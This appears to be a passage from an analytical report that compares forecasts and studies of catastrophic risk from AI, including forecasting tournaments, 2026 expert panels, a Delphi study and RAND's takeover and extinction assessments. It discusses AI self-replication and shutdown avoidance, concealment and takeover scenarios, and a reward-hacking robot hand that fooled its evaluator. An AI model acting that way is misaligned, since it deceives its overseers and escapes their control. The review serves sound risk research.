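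The second finding suggests poor judgement of other people's views, but the first can also be explained without poor judgement. If dangerous AI requires abilities that systems won't have for decades, someone who takes the danger very seriously should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI usually also gave higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have had a general sense that civilisation is fragile, which a good argument about machine learning wouldn't change. Or they may have thought the dangers are connected, for instance because better AI would help people make biological weapons.

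### Percentages and odds

The steep drop in the public's estimates, mentioned in the previous section, comes from the institute's survey of several hundred people. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts. After they saw a list of rare events and answered in odds, their median fell to 1 in 30 million.

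The lower figure isn't necessarily the better one. When the organisers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything they had been shown. The examples and the answer format changed together, so the comparison can't show which had more effect.

By September 2024 the institute hadn't tried this with superforecasters or experts. One employee expected a smaller effect, because experts had settled views and superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. But even an effect hundreds of times smaller would matter, since a thousandfold reduction would lower the AI experts' 3% estimate to about 1 in 33,000.

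### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities the groups had given to the outcomes that occurred.

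| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The outcomes aren't independent, since language models improved at all of these tasks for much the same reasons. If they are treated as a single result, the evidence favours the experts' picture of AI progress by only about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

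Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they expected fast change in general, and AI did change fast.

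Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules work well. Medians of many forecasts were much more accurate than individual forecasts, but they still did not beat the trend rule.

Forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-range risk. The superforecasters' good record therefore gives less support to their 0.38% estimate than it first seems to. The AI results also do not show that the experts' 3% estimate is right, because someone can predict test scores well and still misjudge whether the resulting systems would kill people.

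The lack of correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about extinction is fairly weak evidence in itself. The best and worst groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations in accuracy, so the questions barely separated good forecasters from average ones, and a real correlation could easily go undetected.

Superforecasters who accept that they underestimated the pace of AI progress should presumably raise their risk estimates, but perhaps not by much. After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey that asked them to assume AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' median under the same assumption was 6%. Most of the gap between the two groups would therefore remain even if they agreed on when AGI would arrive.

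The survey answers also fit poorly with the superforecasters' timelines. If the chance of extinction is 1% given AGI by 2070 and 0.225% overall, the probability of AGI by 2070 can't exceed 22.5%. Yet their median date for advanced AI was 2060. Part of the mismatch may arise because the two questions defined the technology differently, or because the medians come from different people. But some of these forecasters may not have connected their views on progress with their views on danger.

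### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Critics of the tournament thought the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptics typically spent 80 hours on it and the concerned participants 31. Pairs of opponents met on video calls, usually with a moderator, and each had to summarise the other's position.

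Forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined more narrowly than in Ord's work. The definition covered only human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Most AI takeovers with many survivors would not qualify.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress, so the debate itself probably moved people by even less than these amounts. Individual answers varied widely within each group. The most worried sceptic ended at 2%, just below the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

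Each side could give a decent summary of the other's case, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. But one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the project noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned participants' claim that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. Soares had the same disagreement about framing with Carlsmith, over whether it is safety or catastrophe that depends on many things happening.

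To check whether the sceptics objected only to the idea of AI killing everyone, the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median rose to 1%, but the concerned group's was 32%.

### The questions that divided them

Participants and organisers suggested about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement, which the organisers call cruxes. Nearly all had answers due by 2030. A good crux has an uncertain answer that would change someone's mind. In one of the organisers' examples, a forecaster who puts the risk at 20% thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it can, the forecaster's estimate of the risk rises to 28%, and if it can't, the estimate falls to 15.7%. That would have been one of the stronger questions for the concerned group.

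The table gives median answers for some of the most informative questions. The last two columns show each group's estimated probability of existential catastrophe if the answer were yes.

| Question, by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
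| Do major powers go to war? | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Do respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk? | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Do superforecasters change their minds about the risk? | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Do people expect new technology that could cause extinction? | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

Learning the answer to the first question would narrow the disagreement most. The question concerns tests by METR, which checks AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration of such abilities would make them about ten times more worried. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage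 points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

Part of the reason is arithmetic, since by the rule Carlsmith applied to his own numbers, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. People may also interpret the same question differently. Asked to suppose that an AI system resists being switched off, a sceptic might picture a laboratory test that meets the definition on a technicality, while a concerned participant might picture a system holding out against a government.

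The organisers asked each question separately, so nobody knows how people would react if several surprising things happened together. The sceptics might change their estimates much more if evaluators found these abilities, AI wrote better AI and a smaller disaster had already happened than if they learned the answer to only one question.

Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people it trusted had changed their minds. It makes sense to treat such a change as evidence, even if some of this is deference, because if careful colleagues have all become more worried by 2030, they have probably learned something.

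The median participant on either side would learn nothing about the risk from the answers to several popular questions: whether the US economy grew by more than 4% a year, whether governments required tests of AI models, and whether AI safety became a partisan issue.

### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad.

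The two groups differed here mainly on timing. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought that physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people after AI had mastered most of the others.

Some of the agreement comes from the broader list of outcomes. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would be about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times their 0.12% estimate for existential catastrophe. They may expect AI to do terrible harm without ending civilisation for good, or they may expect most of the danger to come after 2100. Either way, the 0.12% alone would give the wrong idea of what they think. One of them said that, to the group, "a 1% risk is a high risk".

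The two groups reasoned differently in reaching their estimates. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and gave little weight to arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the precedent of humans, whose arrival wiped out large mammals on most continents. One commenter pointed out that people who predict a break with the past have to rely on theory, because there is no historical evidence for it yet. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a serious warning sign.

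The accuracy check partly supports both sides. A rule that predicted no change was at least as accurate as individual forecasters across the 38 questions, which supports the sceptics' starting point. But AI progress, the subject that matters most to this dispute, was a clear exception, and people who expected slow change there were badly wrong.

### Questions that now have answers

Nearly all of the 2023 questions stay open until 2030, so by December 2026 those questions could be settled only if the answer was already "yes". The clearest case is whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, which the sceptics gave a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. AI systems have since solved long-standing open problems, so on any ordinary reading the answer is yes.

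The result is impressive, but it is almost no evidence of who was right about the danger, because neither group had expected it to matter much. A yes would put the sceptics' median forecast at 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned group's at 20% instead of about 24%.

The question about METR's tests is much more useful, but it can't be answered "no" before 2030. The answer is "yes" only if evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The question of whether superforecasters and alignment researchers have changed their minds also runs until 2030, though the institute's 2026 panel, covered in the next section, gives more recent forecasts.

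The original tournament also has questions due that year. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

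## The 2026 expert panels

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe again, this time with a larger and broader group than the tournament's. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025, surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public every month. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists, because the institute wanted to cover the full range of expert opinion (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Another study published in June 2026 gives probabilities up to seventy times higher for 2030, mostly because it includes much smaller disasters.

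### Slow and rapid progress

The panel's ninth survey, or wave, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It asked how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Participants answered for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Earlier waves had illustrated rapid progress with AI that finds new cures for cancer on its own and does years of research in days or weeks.

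The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for each scenario. The answers to questions that don't specify a scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Chance of an AI-related global catastrophe (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
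| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The scenarios describe only the state of AI in 2030. Slow progress until then could still be followed by very powerful systems in the 2040s, so the 2% estimate does not assume a century without such systems.

The gap between 2% and 10% measures the danger that fast progress adds only if the two worlds are otherwise alike, and they probably aren't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an everyday example of a conditional question, which is how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Voters might turn to the Democrats because the economy is already weakening. Crashes would then follow Democratic wins more often, even if the wins caused none of them.

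The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless, and expects rapid progress in 20% of careful worlds and 80% of reckless ones. The risk of catastrophe is 1% in a careful world and 9% in a reckless one, however fast AI improves. If progress is rapid, the world is probably reckless, and the forecaster's estimate of the risk is 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 1%, or 7.4%. If progress is slow, it is 2.6%. The estimate is nearly three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, even though slowing AI down would not reduce the risk.

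The bias can also make the gap understate the effect of speed. For example, if a frightening accident in 2028 led governments to halt AI development, slow progress would be a sign of danger. The institute claims only to identify the extra risk "partially". Faster progress probably causes some of the gap, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt.

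The panel has not settled how likely the rapid scenario is either. In its first wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality in 2030, and the institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows why the two differ. With three scenarios, someone certain that exactly 23% of panelists would choose rapid progress would also be certain that another scenario would get more votes. The institute has since corrected its wording.

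The panel's median of 5% by 2100 is well below the 12% that AI specialists gave for the same level of harm in the 2022 tournament. The two groups are mostly different people, and the panel's median also reflects the views of economists and policy researchers, so the lower figure doesn't mean experts have become less worried.

Neither figure is an estimate of existential risk. The AI specialists' medians in the tournament implied that about one AI catastrophe in four would lead to extinction. If the panel's experts accepted that ratio, their 5% would mean an extinction risk of a little over 1% by 2100.

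### AI's share of the danger

The panel also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. The institute divided each expert's estimate of the risk from AI by their estimate of the total risk. AI's median share was about 67% if progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. AI also accounts for more than half of the total risk in Ord's table, but that table covers existential catastrophes and does not assume rapid progress by 2030.

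If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the total risk by 2100 at 15% and the risk from AI at 10%. When no scenario is specified, the medians are 10% and 5%. Subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate, but the risk from other causes is about 5 percentage points in both cases. The experts therefore don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make wars and pandemics much less deadly, which Pamlin and Armstrong thought was one benefit a powerful AI might bring.

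Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial in their own right. Part of this dispute is about how to classify catastrophes with more than one cause. If terrorists use a chatbot to design a virus, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another to the virus, and the two would report different shares even if they agreed about what could happen.

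The panelists disagreed more substantively about whether an AI disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public's median was 35%. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

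A single airliner crash could pass that threshold. Superforecasters were more worried than experts here, whereas in 2022 they had been much less worried about AI killing a tenth of humanity. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for a global catastrophe. Agreement about accidents is weak evidence that the old gap has closed, because someone could expect a deadly accident and also think it would prevent anything worse.

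Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count as a restriction on initial release because the models were already out, but it shows that a government was willing to step in.

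### When the experts expect AGI

In the previous wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel answered questions about AGI. A commercial system meets the panel's definition if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed.

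Participants gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, or 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it would arrive before 2100. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, or 60% overall, so their overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

Combining the two waves gives a rough idea of how dangerous the experts think AGI would be. Assuming that only AGI could cause a global catastrophe, a 5% risk by 2100 and an 80% chance of AGI imply a risk of about 6% once AGI exists. Ord's closest estimate is 20%, but it covers a more capable system and a wider set of outcomes. The panel's AGI could do excellent office work at an affordable price without being capable of a takeover.

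Between 2025 and 2026, the panel raised its estimate of how important AI would be by 2040. Participants used a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, like the credit card, and level 8 a technology of the century, like electricity. Among the people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 0.36 to 0.17.

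One of the experts' short-term forecasts had nearly been reached before the survey closed. METR measures how long software tasks take a human expert, then finds the longest tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the wave began, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

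### Progress since June

Much of the later evidence counts against the slow scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress, including AI experts, though they did better than superforecasters. Most of those months came before June, so this is better evidence about how the panel tends to forecast than about AI progress over the summer.

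In a more recent forecasting comparison, Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI systems have also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with a world in which AI is only an assistant.

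The rapid scenario still requires much more of AI. Four of the ten professionals each beat every AI system in Wilson's comparison, and neither forecasting nor mathematics tests physical work. But AI has four more years to meet the description, and the slow scenario already looks unlikely. If someone now gave rapid progress a 60% chance and slow progress 40%, ignoring anything in between, the experts' risk estimates of 10% and 2% for those scenarios would combine to 6.8% by 2100, somewhat above the 5% the experts gave in June.

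No later wave appears to have revised the risk forecasts by early December 2026. The tenth, from June 16 to July 7, covered benefits instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that difference lasted for fifty years, it would come to about 57 million fewer deaths with rapid progress. The extra 8 points of catastrophe risk by 2100, multiplied by the 800 million deaths needed to count as a catastrophe, come to at least 64 million expected deaths. These totals are crude and rest on conditional forecasts, but they show why someone could accept all the panel's numbers and still be unsure whether to want faster progress.

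In September the institute also began publishing forecasts from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how, each week, each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short explanation. On September 10, the median forecast of four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the experts' figures. These numbers deserve some attention because an AI model had matched the superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July. But that short-range record has the same limits as the superforecasters' own, and the models can look up what Ord and the panel have already estimated, so their forecasts are not independent.

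### The Delphi study

The Delphi method collects anonymous answers over several rounds and shows participants the group's answers and reasons between rounds, so they can learn from one another without knowing who is senior. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used it with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025 the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy violations to misalignment. They could revise their ratings in October and November, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Each person rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

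For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

| Mean chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
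| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, reports as its first finding that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. "Catastrophic" here includes harms far short of existential ones. The experts could apply it to a harm that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to democracy or privacy. The forecasting panel's threshold for deaths is about 800 times as high, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion.

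Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. After testing it, they raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Ordinary crime could still exceed the higher threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion, though AI would be responsible for only part of it.

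One person could therefore consistently hold both sets of numbers, such as a 21% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities will cause a million deaths or $100 billion of losses by 2030, and a 0.3% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by then. The Delphi figures are also means, whereas the panel's are medians. The Delphi respondents rated their own specialities, and some had volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more concerned than other experts.

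The experts did not estimate the combined probability of the 18 risks, and it can't be calculated from their separate estimates because the categories overlap. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. With a 10% chance for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>) if the risks were independent, but it could be close to 10% if the same few events accounted for every category.

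The low threshold suits the study's purpose of helping governments and companies decide what to work on first. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of such losses within five years as intolerable. The study is less useful for judging loss of control, which has no separate estimate and could fall under misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

Its main ranking also uses average severity, which gives heavy weight to harms that are nearly certain but moderate. Misalignment falls outside the top five on that measure, while false information is in it, even though the experts gave misalignment the higher chance of catastrophe, at about 17% against 12.8%. They also disagreed more about misalignment than about dangers such as cybercrime, for which past losses give everyone a common starting point.

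## RAND's studies for policymakers

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, has published two studies that assess the danger from AI without giving a headline probability. A 2024 assessment compares AI with five other threats and finds no compelling evidence that AI could take over within thirty years. A 2025 study examines whether AI could kill every human being, and its lead author concludes that this would be very hard but not impossible. The study does not test whether AI could take control while most people survived, the outcome Ord stresses.

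### Six threats compared

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the risk of global catastrophe and human extinction over the next thirty years. The agencies turned to RAND, whose *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) reviews the unclassified research on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

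The law defines existential risk as a risk of extinction, so it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. Its definition of global catastrophic risk is much looser than the forecasters' threshold of 10% of humanity, and covers anything that could significantly set back civilisation worldwide. Willis and colleagues interpreted both terms broadly, considering deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities, including people's control over their surroundings. They reasoned that an event that killed few people could still be a catastrophe if it brought society to a halt.

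| Threat | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Makes other catastrophes worse, destabilises society, may disempower people | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Nuclear war | Billions dead, possibly extinction through ecological damage | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
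| Pandemic | Mass death and social disruption | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| Climate change | Deaths and disrupted ecosystems | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weak for tipping points |
| Asteroid or comet | Possible extinction | One 3 km wide about every 10 million years | Craters and tracked orbits |
| Supervolcano | Damaged ecosystems, unstable societies | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, less clear what they do globally |

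The figures in the likelihood column don't all measure the same thing. Those for volcanoes and asteroids are rates of the events themselves, most of which would leave survivors. At one supereruption every 15,000 years, our species has lived through about thirteen.

"Deeply uncertain" is a technical term here for a problem in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces interact, what probabilities to use or how to value the possible outcomes. The chance of AI causing a catastrophe also depends on decisions about safety that people have yet to make.

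Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not basing the comparison on probabilities. They would have little confidence in any estimate for several of the threats, even one drawn from carefully structured expert forecasts, because the evidence is so thin. The threats also arise from such different processes that ranking them by a single number would hide more than it revealed. Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 chart, which set AI beside asteroids, illustrates the second problem.

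They do quote other people's numbers. For AI, they cite the AI Impacts surveys and a similar 2019 survey with a median of 2%, and treat them as evidence of what the field believes. Their table of nuclear estimates mistakenly lists Ord's figure as 0.01%. *The Precipice* gives 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%.

### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues see AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire", because software, unlike an asteroid or a bomb, has no physical force of its own. People who want to cause a catastrophe might use AI to help them, or a system that nobody intended to be harmful might influence something important, such as a power grid, in ways that conflict with human goals.

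They explain the second route with the same kind of failure that Ord saw in an Atari game. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. Punishing a system for lying can fail in a similar way. An evaluator can punish only the lies it detects, so the system may learn to lie better.

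In a nuclear crisis, a leader might order retaliation because a warning system falsely reported an attack. Willis and colleagues think this is much more likely than a machine launching weapons that no human meant to use. In finance, they point to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new software. Neither case requires AI that is smarter than people. But Willis and colleagues found "inadequate evidence" that such effects would add up to a global catastrophe within thirty years.

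That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their discussion of the environment, where they judge AI about as likely as humans to cause a global environmental catastrophe, "which seems high as it is". Perhaps they meant that AI would add little to an existing danger. They give no probabilities, so a reader can't check whether the two statements agree, and "inadequate evidence" could describe a risk of 5% or one of 0.01%.

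### The judgement on takeover

Willis and colleagues treat an AI takeover separately. They call its likelihood over a century unknowable and see "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next thirty years. They write that even if people lost control of a highly capable system, it is unclear how a catastrophe would follow. They describe such scenarios as thought exercises among philosophers of AI.

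This is the weakest part of the assessment. The footnote supporting the thirty-year judgement cites two works, one about AI consciousness and the other about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. A machine could take control without being conscious or gaining its abilities suddenly. Nor does a lack of evidence that something can happen show that it can't. Elsewhere in the assessment, Willis and colleagues warn readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability.

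Their own framework also contains an answer to their question about how a catastrophe would follow. It counts the loss of human capabilities as one of four kinds of catastrophic harm, and control over one's surroundings as one of those capabilities. If people could never again overrule the systems running their society, that would seem to count as a catastrophic harm, even if nobody died.

The thirty years end in about 2054, and the experts on the 2026 forecasting panel gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Someone who accepts that forecast could still think a takeover unlikely, but would need a reason other than powerful systems not existing by then.

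Willis and colleagues expect that over the coming decade the risk from supervolcanoes will stay constant, the risk from asteroids will stay constant or fall as detection improves, and the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics will grow. Their table also lists the risk from AI as increasing, but they write in the accompanying text that the uncertainty is too large to determine the change with any confidence. Together, the table and text suggest that the risk from AI will probably rise by an amount nobody can estimate. Better safety methods or agreements on safe development could offset some of the rise.

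RAND's researchers list measures for AI that include continued human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols are in place. They put unaligned AGI among the poorly understood threats that could reach the whole world, and they think existing emergency plans are not enough for such threats. Because of the uncertainty, they recommend strategies that would work tolerably well in many different futures over one that is ideal for a single forecast.

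### Whether AI could kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, led the 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with an engineer and a mathematician. He explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team was sceptical of forecasts that put the chance of extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%, and doubted that they helped policymakers. Instead, it started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", and tried to disprove it. The team had reasoned that people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered for AI to kill them all.

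The researchers asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to. They also set a very high bar for extinction, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A disaster would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million to leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the threshold used in the 2022 tournament.

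They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed.
- **Pandemics.** The team considered extinction plausible, but an AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Climate change.** Speeding up ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move to places that remained habitable. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without being stopped.

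The 2024 assessment also found that a war fought with existing or foreseeable nuclear arsenals would be unlikely to cause extinction. Since both studies come from RAND, this adds only modest support.

According to Scientific American, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

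The hypothesis did not fare especially well, since two of the three threats offered a route that might work. It survives mainly because of the word "conclusively", as nobody can describe a future catastrophe in enough detail to be conclusive about it. The method is also lopsided. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failed scenarios can't prove it, because an untested one might still work.

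The study is more persuasive about physical limits. Greater intelligence does not by itself create more warheads or make the planet smaller, and it can't keep a power station running without workers or machines to maintain it. An AI that killed the people who supplied its electricity and replaced its chips would soon stop working. A system with the goal of staying in operation would therefore have a strong reason not to attack until robots could do those jobs. Its dependence on people is much less of an obstacle to taking control, since they could stay at work.

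The requirement that an AI adopt extinction as an objective is more doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for a deliberate attack, because hunting down the last survivors would take persistence. But Pamlin and Armstrong described a danger in which machines displace humans while pursuing some other goal. People have driven many species to extinction by taking over their habitat, without intending to. The three scenarios don't cover an AI economy that drives humans to extinction in the same way.

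Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, saying a halt makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. That doesn't follow from the team's results. Someone could value the benefits highly and still accept a delay if the risk were large enough, and the study doesn't estimate how large it is. His other recommendations are easier to defend. Fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics would make extinction less likely whether the cause was an AI or a human government.

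### Control without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that warns the public about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. Its main objection is that conquerors rarely kill everyone to gain control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population. The Observatory argues that an AI that had gained control of humanity could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

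The percentage is less informative than it looks, because the Dutch were already losing to an invading army, and Britain lost a larger share of its people to bombing over the following year without surrendering. But the general point about conquest is sound, and it changes what the RAND study shows. Vermeer's team imagined an AI attacking a world that people still ran. If an AI already ran the world, it would have the physical systems and human helpers that the team listed as requirements, and little need to hide.

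A reader commenting on the reply objected that it unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the study within that limit, but it doesn't justify using the study's answer as reassurance about AI in general. It also leaves open whether a system that had won control would want people dead, which Ord doubts.

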